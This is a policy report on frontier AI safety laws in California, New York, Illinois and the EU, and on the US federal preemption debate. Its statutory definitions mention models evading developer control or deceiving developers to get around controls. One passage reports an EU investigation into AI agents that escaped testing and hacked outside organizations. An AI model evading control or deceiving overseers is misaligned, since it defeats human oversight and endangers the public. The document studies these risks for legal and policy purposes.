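# Safety Rules for Advanced AI That Are Proposed but Not Yet Law, and the Dispute over Federal Preemption

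## Safety guardrails and the ways a law can require them

AI safety guardrails are duties and practices meant to prevent, detect or limit serious harm from an AI model. As of December 2026, no United States federal statute imposes them on the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models. Three states have passed laws that do. California's was the first and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois became the third state on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Members of Congress disagree about what may replace these laws. Rep. Sara Jacobs' press release of 19 November,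 *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), outlines a bill that would let states go further than the federal rules. Rep. Lori Trahan issued an updated summary of a competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, the same day, Targeted News Service reported. Her *Section-by-Section Summary* of that act includes a clause aimed at displacing the three state laws.

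### Which models and companies the laws cover

California's law defines a frontier model in two steps, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations in total, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adjust a model's behavior). A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips working together would need a little under four months.

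A frontier developer is a company that has trained a frontier model or has started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers. The New York State Assembly's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same two numbers.

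Lawmakers use computing operations as a proxy for dangerous capability, which is their actual concern. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead defines the frontier by capability directly, covering models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. A company planning a training run can calculate its computing budget in advance, but it cannot know whether it will meet the capability test, because that depends on what its competitors release in the meantime. California's statute directs the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to favor ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

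The weak point of a computing threshold is outside verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on figures developers report about themselves and have no independent technical means of checking them. A developer might also stay under the threshold by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, or by splitting a training run across reporting boundaries. The threshold also stays fixed, while the computing used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. Researchers disagree about whether the measure is good enough. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites some who favor well-executed computing thresholds, others who reject them as poor proxies for risk, and others who would use them only alongside more direct measures of danger.

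Even the number of models above the line is uncertain. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, uses estimates by the research group Epoch AI. As of May 2026, it counted three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25, where the European Union's strictest tier begins, and 10^26. No Anthropic or Google model is among the three. That probably reflects how little outsiders know about training runs more than the size of those companies' models, since California's mandatory transparency reports need not state how much computing a model's training took.

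California's legislature wrote that the revenue threshold was meant to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that their models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk too. Governor Gavin Newsom had raised that concern in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor, warning that a law confined to the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". New York nonetheless moved toward a revenue test. Its amendment dropped an earlier definition of a large developer based on computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells little would escape the "large" category in both states. Trahan's bill would cover most such companies because its large tier requires $1 billion in AI development spending but only $50 million in revenue.

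### What counts as a catastrophic risk

In California's statute a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
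- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

Harm from information already publicly accessible in similar form does not count, nor does lawful federal government activity. New York's bill uses the same wording, and the definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins with the same words.

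The phrase "single incident" narrows the definition considerably. If a model helped thousands of unconnected criminals commit small frauds that added up to $1 billion, the total would probably not qualify. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observed that an earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, omitted the phrase, but the FRONTIER Act summary includes it. None of these American definitions covers discrimination or invasions of privacy. European rules are broader, and according to CSIS they cover violations of fundamental rights and serious environmental harm.

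A critical safety incident is an event that has already happened and that the developer must report. California and New York recognize four kinds: tampering with or stealing a model in a way that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

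### The guardrails lawmakers propose

Most proposals draw on the same stock of measures.

- Published safety framework: the developer writes down how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and makes the document public.
- Testing before release: the developer, or someone else, examines what a model can do and how it behaves before customers get it.
- Outside audit: an independent body checks whether the developer follows its framework and the law, or whether the framework is adequate.
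- Incident reporting: the developer notifies an authority of a critical safety incident within a fixed time.
- Whistleblower protection: the developer may not punish employees who report dangers or violations.
- Security of model weights: the developer protects the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards.
- Power to halt a model: an official may order a developer to suspend or restrict a model that poses a serious danger.
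- Liability and insurance: the developer pays for harm its model causes, and holds coverage so that the money is there.

A tester might measure whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, while an auditor might check whether the company ran that test when its framework called for it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants federal law to provide for both testing and auditing. Several federal proposals would have the government license private bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to assess how developers manage risk.

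CSIS compared nine frameworks, including state bills, the European code of practice and a proposal by the AI company Anthropic. All nine called for risk assessment, risk mitigation and a safety framework published in some form. They agreed much less on outside evaluation, which California's legislature added to its bill in July 2025 and removed before passage. CSIS also concluded, in an analysis running through June 2026, that mandatory shutdown provisions had lost support since SB 1047. That conclusion already looks outdated at the federal level, where Trahan's bill and the Jacobs outline both include an emergency power to stop a dangerous model.

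A central question in many liability proposals is whether to include a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from lawsuits or penalties if it meets stated conditions, such as passing an audit. This protection gives developers a reason to comply, but an injured person may recover nothing if the audit missed the problem.

### Four degrees of legal force

Laws with testing provisions can differ widely in what they require of a developer. The loosest arrangement is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates models before release under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary framework for giving the government early access. A developer can decline to take part without violating a statute or owing a fine.

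A disclosure law can penalize a developer for failing to report properly, but it largely lets the developer decide what to test. In California, a large frontier developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the day it deploys a new frontier model. It must also state how far outside evaluators took part, though a company that used none can comply by saying so. A large developer must also follow its own published framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so, which makes a promise in the framework to run a particular test binding. But the company chooses what to promise, and it can change the promise by publishing the new version of the framework with a justification within 30 days.

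Under a duty to meet a standard, the developer no longer decides whether to test. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, using their own staff or outsiders. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details and calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already considered safe and for providers who cannot find qualified experts. A stricter standard would cover the result as well as the procedure. Trahan's bill applies such a standard to risk management as a whole. An IVO would assess whether the largest developers' precautions are adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessment would depend heavily on how the assessor weighs medical or economic gains against a small chance of mass death, and the summary gives no method for this.

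The strongest form is a permission rule, which bars a developer from releasing a model until an authority approves it. A law can also require government testing without requiring approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a framework that would make CAISI evaluate models before release but would not let it block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute argues that such a requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. Under a permission rule, a slow agency would instead delay the release.

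No US statute requires permission to release a frontier model. The White House considered requiring something similar in spring 2026, when National Economic Council Director Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe", but the June order settled on voluntary access. The government may have gone further in practice. On 12 June it used an export control directive to cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's framework a de facto licensing system whose terms were still unpublished in October. Unlike licensing, an emergency power to halt releases would let developers release models by default. Trahan's bill would require the Commerce Secretary to justify a halt order if the developer contested it.

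### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It was the main complaint against the Great American AI Act, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. The doctrine rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to follow them. Regulations that a federal agency issues under a statute can also displace state law, but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute. This helps explain why President Trump's December 2025 order on AI relied on a task force to challenge state laws in court and on possible limits to federal funding, and why the White House then asked Congress to legislate.

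Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by specifying in a statute which ones it displaces. Without such a provision, courts may still find conflict preemption when a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Courts also recognize field preemption, which applies when federal law regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state law.

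A federal floor is a national minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling bars states from setting stricter rules. For example, New York gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while the Great American AI Act would have allowed 15 days in cases without imminent danger. New York could keep its shorter deadline if Congress enacted the 15 days as a floor, but not if it enacted them as a ceiling. States can also choose to accept federal rules without being preempted. California's law lets its Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of the state's own.

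The Constitution does not require Congress to replace the state laws it removes with new duties. A proposed ten-year moratorium would have displaced a wide range of state AI laws, but the Senate struck it from a budget bill by 99 to 1 in July 2025. The narrower Great American AI Act would have supplied federal duties and barred, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The limits of "development" are hard to define, however. The Future of Privacy Forum reasoned that a chatbot law about how a company offers its product would probably survive, but one that forced changes in training might not. Trahan's office said the draft would also displace a California law on disclosing training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

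Most preemption proposals would keep generally applicable law, which binds everyone and does not single out AI. The main example is negligence law, which requires a person or company to pay for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. The White House would bar states from regulating AI development but let them keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Trahan's bill has a similar clause.

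Such a clause protects less than it seems to. Federal car safety law, for example, forbids a state to set its own vehicle standard on a matter that a federal standard covers, unless the two are identical. It also says that meeting the federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability at common law, the judge-made law that includes negligence. Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda that had no airbag and sued the company for negligent design. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Company* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against her, five to four, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among airbags and other restraints, and a verdict that made airbags compulsory would have defeated that plan. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the court allowed a suit over a type of seat belt because preserving the manufacturer's choice had not been a significant aim of the regulation.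 If Congress gave AI developers a choice of testing methods, whether a state jury could find one of those methods negligent might depend on why Congress had left the choice open.

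## What the law now requires of frontier developers and what it leaves out

California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and South Korea have enacted binding safety rules for companies that train frontier models, though South Korea's fines are very small. The three state laws closely resemble each other because New York rewrote its act in 2026 to follow California's, and Illinois then borrowed from both. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the result as a common state-level model. European law covers more kinds of risk than the state laws do and allows much larger fines.

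| Law | Who bears the heaviest duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Attorney General, with an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
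| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Attorney General, with the state emergency management agency | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

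### California

Of the three state laws, only SB 53 is already in force. Some of its duties apply to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue. A developer must publish a short report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days in most cases. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

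Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. AGORA's copy of the statute lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what precautions it then takes, how it reviews those precautions before release, and how it secures the weights of unreleased models. The framework must also explain how the company uses outside assessors and who inside the company makes sure it follows the framework.

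The statute sets the topics a developer must cover but lets the developer decide most of the substance. A developer could set its danger threshold so high that none of its planned models would reach it, and the Attorney General could probably penalize that developer only for misdescribing the threshold or breaking its own rules. The legislature seems to have understood this, because it wrote in the act's opening findings that it intended to create more transparency and that safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care".

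A model that a company uses only in-house triggers no public report, because the statute defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. A company could therefore use a powerful model for its own research for months before the public learned anything about the risks. SB 53 does require the framework to address risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of those risks, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public cannot obtain these summaries because the act exempts them from California's public records law.

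Companies may also remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

The act's whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower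 law.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only large frontier developers are liable for them. A smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would break the law but could not be fined under it. New York and Illinois drafted their main penalty clauses the same way.

SB 53 also does not apply to the extent that it strictly conflicts with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. A federal agency could therefore set aside part of California's law for one company by contract, without a vote in Congress.

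### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza and colleagues. The text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows that the amendment repealed the article the first act created and replaced it with one that repeats much of California's wording.

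New York differs from California mainly in how it will administer the law. An office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will receive the reports and can write rules to implement the act. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement naming its main owners and contacts. It must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company in the "large" category.

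New York's law differs from California's in other, less obvious ways. It requires a framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase missing from California's statute. Developers need the office's agreement to depart from New York's three-month schedule for reporting internal risks, whereas under California's law they can set their own schedule. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research. Its amended act has no whistleblower section.

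State officials are already preparing for the RAISE Act. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, and the Department of Financial Services has opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. Governor Hochul has said New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", according to Spangler (2026) in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. That would probably take a new statute, because the additional requirements that the oversight office may consider under the act concern reporting and publication.

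Illinois's law takes effect in stages. Companies must register from 1 January 2027 and renew their registration every year. The duties to publish transparency reports and to report incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as New York's, have no later start date, so they begin with the act. The safety framework and annual outside audit become compulsory on 1 January 2028, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Illinois will therefore require large developers to summarize risk assessments made under their frameworks a year before it requires them to have frameworks. This matters little as long as California's law stands, because the same companies generally need a framework there.

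The audit is the largest addition to California's model, but Illinois also protects more whistleblowers. According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, SB 315 repeats California's protections for risk staff. It also amends Illinois's general Whistleblower Act to bar any employer from retaliating against any employee who in good faith reports a violation of SB 315.

Like California, New York and Illinois let companies comply with state requirements by following federal rules. New York's option, like California's, covers only incident reporting, and New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would treat compliance with a federal law as compliance with its entire act, but only if the federal law also required an equivalent audit, which none yet does. If Congress passed such a law, developers could follow it instead of most of Illinois's rules, even if it didn't preempt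 state law.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". This is a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the European market, either because the models reach so many people or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

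artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure behind it.

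The voluntary Code of Practice explains in more detail what broad legal terms such as "adequate" and "state-of-the-art" mean. The European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the small number of companies with systemic-risk models. Companies can use the code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a formal technical standard. A company that follows neither the code nor the standard must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The Commission reports that most relevant providers have signed the code.

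For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission says it prefers to hold technical discussions with companies before using its formal powers.

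Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a provider with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

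A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the package delayed the rules for many "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software used in hiring and credit decisions. Those rules now begin in December 2027 or later. The Omnibus did not postpone the duties described here, and the National Law Review confirms that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for overseeing AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

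In the first serious test of these powers, the AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped from testing and hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such a case.

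The Act's wording offers some support to each side. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, but Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development. A company could argue that an unreleased model under test falls outside the definition. That argument would be much weaker for a model that was already on sale when the company tested it.

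The AI Office may also have too few people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

### Other countries

Elsewhere, binding rules aimed at catastrophic risk were rare in early 2026, with South Korea the main exception. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks and to monitor safety incidents, but its fines are capped at 30 million won (about $20,000). China requires companies offering certain generative AI services to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, but those rules deal largely with content, and its guidance on catastrophic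 risks was voluntary. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 calls on companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties. The United Kingdom had no statute imposing safety duties specifically on frontier developers. Its AI Security Institute tested models by agreement with the companies, and the government had not introduced the legislation it promised in 2024.

### Which guardrails are missing

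The table shows the law as of 5 December 2026. "Partly required" means the law deals with a guardrail indirectly, for example by making developers disclose what they do without setting a minimum. Where a state law has not yet taken effect, the year it starts is in brackets, and "partly" means the duty will be only partial once the law is in force.

| Guardrail | California | New York | Illinois | US federal | EU |
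|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration or notice to an authority | Absent | Not yet in force (2027) | Not yet in force (2027) | Absent | Required |
| Published safety framework | Required | Not yet in force (2027) | Not yet in force (2028) | Absent | Partly required |
| Testing before release | Partly required | Not yet in force (2027, partly) | Not yet in force (2027, partly) | Absent | Required |
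| Outside audit | Absent | Absent | Not yet in force (2028) | Absent | Absent |
| Incident reporting | Required | Not yet in force (2027) | Not yet in force (2027) | Absent | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Required | Absent | Not yet in force (2027) | Absent | Required |
| Security of model weights | Partly required | Not yet in force (2027, partly) | Not yet in force (2028, partly) | Absent | Required |
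| Obeying an official order to halt a model | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required |
| AI-specific liability or insurance | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The federal column is empty because Congress has not imposed any of these duties on frontier developers, and CAISI's testing and the June 2026 order are both voluntary. The government used export controls against Anthropic, but those controls govern who may receive a technology and do not require every developer to test its models or report incidents.

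Whether preemption would weaken safety regulation depends heavily on what Congress enacts, because the table's federal column is now empty. If Congress displaced the three state laws without replacing them, every American cell would read "absent", and American developers' only binding frontier safety duties would come from foreign law. A federal law that imposed its own duties could instead leave developers with stronger rules than they have now.

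Under these laws, no state official can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. California's Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company lies about a risk or ignores its own framework. A company that honestly disclosed a serious risk, followed a permissive framework and released the model anyway would probably not have violated SB 53. New York's act gives the office no safety test for refusing a disclosure statement, though its ban on operating without one may resemble licensing.

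State laws only partly require testing and the security of weights. A large developer must keep its own published promises, but it does not have to run a specified test or reach a specified level of security. California requires the developer's framework to cover the protection of unreleased weights, but a thief could do just as much with the weights of a model that customers already use through the company's servers.

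New York's lack of a whistleblower section matters less than it looks in the table, because the state's general labor law already protects employees who report violations of law or substantial dangers to public safety. New York still lacks the additional procedures in California and Illinois, especially the anonymous internal reporting channel and the monthly updates.

The EU does not require the kind of outside audit that Illinois will, but the AI Office can itself examine a company's compliance and evaluate its models, so a public regulator can do some of the work that Illinois assigns to private auditors. Publishing a framework is only a partial duty in Europe because it comes from the Code of Practice. Article 55 requires providers to manage their risks but not to publish a framework.

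The bottom row of the table is empty for every jurisdiction. New York and Illinois expressly deny private citizens a right to sue over violations of their acts, and in California only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. All three acts leave existing law in place, so an injured person could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. The EU's revised product liability directive will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it applies to defective products in general and does not require AI developers to carry insurance.

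### What lawmakers cut

Several of the empty state cells had contents in earlier bills. The most ambitious was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some costly modified versions of them. A developer would have had to:

- build in the ability to shut the model down promptly before starting to train it
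- protect the model against theft and unauthorized modification
- assess, before release, whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure
- take reasonable care to put safeguards in place
- hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2026
- keep the model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm

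The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, so a company that had published its weights would not have had to disable copies on other people's computers. SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough capacity to train a covered model.

Its penalties were larger than those in SB 53. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model whose computing cost $100 million, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction.

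Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which Goodwin describes as a less strict successor. Between the two, an expert group he convened recommended principles for frontier AI policy, which the legislature cited approvingly in SB 53. SB 53 kept the written safety plan, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but dropped the shutdown capability, the ban on unsafe release and the duties on computing clusters.

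The outside audit requirement, which the legislature added to SB 53 in July 2025, nearly became law. The bill tracker LegiPlex's summary, *Artificial intelligence models*, still lists an annual audit as a requirement, but the California Legislature's analysis of the same title, written after the 5 September amendments, does not list audits among the bill's main provisions.

New York's bill went through a similar change after it passed. The version legislators approved in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It required them to put appropriate safeguards in place before release and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The *Guide to the RAISE Act* notes that developers also had to review their safety protocols every year. The maximum fines were $10 million for a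 first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The 2026 amendment removed the ban on unsafe releases and the specific requirements for safeguards and test records, and it cut the maximum fines by 90%. It also dropped a clause, quoted by the National Law Review, that extended the law to certain smaller models trained on a larger model's outputs. In return, New York got the new office, mandatory disclosure statements and regular reports on the risks of internal use, none of which were in the June text.

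The ban on releasing unsafe models was probably the most important duty dropped from both states' bills. Under ordinary negligence law, a court usually decides whether a company acted reasonably after someone has been hurt. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General raise that question before any harm occurred. But developers would have had to predict what a court would consider an unreasonable risk, with few accepted tests and no earlier cases to guide them. Lawmakers could have partly solved this by defining specific tests or letting a regulator define them. They chose to require disclosure instead, which is easier to comply with but lets a company release a model that its own assessment shows to be dangerous.

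Illinois has since revived the audit requirement, which Levi and colleagues call a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. The audits will begin in 2028, two years later than they would have under SB 1047.

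## The case for one national standard that replaces state rules

Supporters of a single federal standard argue largely from the fact that a company trains a frontier model once, at great expense, and offers the same model in all fifty states. If Illinois required a particular safety procedure during training, customers in Texas would use a model trained that way. The Illinois legislature would have set the rule for the whole country, and voters in other states could not vote out the legislators who wrote it. The findings in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) describe model development as a matter of national economic significance "requiring uniform Federal oversight".

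The argument for a national standard is weaker for rules about how AI is used. A hospital in Oregon can follow different rules from a hospital in Ohio while both use the same model, and many supporters of a national standard would leave such rules to the states. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, has argued that Congress should regulate how companies build models while states police harmful uses within their borders.

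Supporters also want developers to answer to one set of rules. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, warns that multiple state laws would duplicate reporting or impose contradictory requirements, which could force a company to build separate products or leave a state. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said the FRONTIER Act would give developers "a single, clear national standard to build on" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte, a California Republican and the bill's lead sponsor, said it would also keep the United States ahead in AI.

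The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). OpenAI took a similar position in March 2025, when it asked the White House for relief from hundreds of proposed state AI bills and offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return. That August, it made a more modest suggestion to Governor Newsom that California treat developers as meeting state requirements if they had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European code of practice. California could have agreed to this without an act of Congress, and SB 53 does accept equivalent federal rules for incident reporting.

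Catastrophic risk gives supporters another reason to prefer federal rules. A pathogen released in one state would spread to others, and the agencies that know most about weapons and foreign hackers are federal. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, makes perhaps the best version of this argument in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), despite opposing the first of the 2026 bills as written. Bullock argues that AI may need serious regulation within ten years and possibly within two, that only the federal government has the resources and constitutional standing to regulate it, and that an agency cannot build the necessary expertise in a few months.

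According to Bullock, xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a bare framework that describes its practices in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for such frameworks by regulation if Congress gave it the power. Bullock expects a similar problem in Illinois, where auditors would compete to cause developers the least trouble because developers will pay them and the audit law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules.

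All this is a better argument for passing a federal law than for removing state ones. Congress could give the Commerce Department these powers and leave California's law in place. To justify displacing state rules, supporters need to show that the federal and state rules would interfere with each other, but the three state laws are so alike that the contradictions King fears have mostly not yet appeared. A company facing a 72-hour reporting deadline in New York and a 15-day deadline in California can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. The more immediate reason for displacement is political, since many Republicans in Congress will not accept new federal duties unless state rules give way.

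### From the moratorium to the executive order

The first serious attempt to block state rules came in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. Obernolte supported it. Bullock writes that it would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". Senate Republicans made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money, and a late compromise would have shortened it to five years. The compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

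That margin overstates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate, voted to remove it once it had no chance of passing. But a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and Republicans held one, so they could have passed the moratorium without Democratic votes if they had agreed among themselves.

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried again to preempt state AI rules, using the defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so lawmakers can attach measures to it that might fail alone. President Trump backed the effort, writing that month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Andy Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). The leaders dropped the idea in early December after members of both parties objected.

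Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. The order, which imposed no safety duties on developers, directed the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program's funding. It told White House advisers to draft the legislative recommendation that became the March framework, but not to propose preempting state laws on child safety or state purchases of AI.

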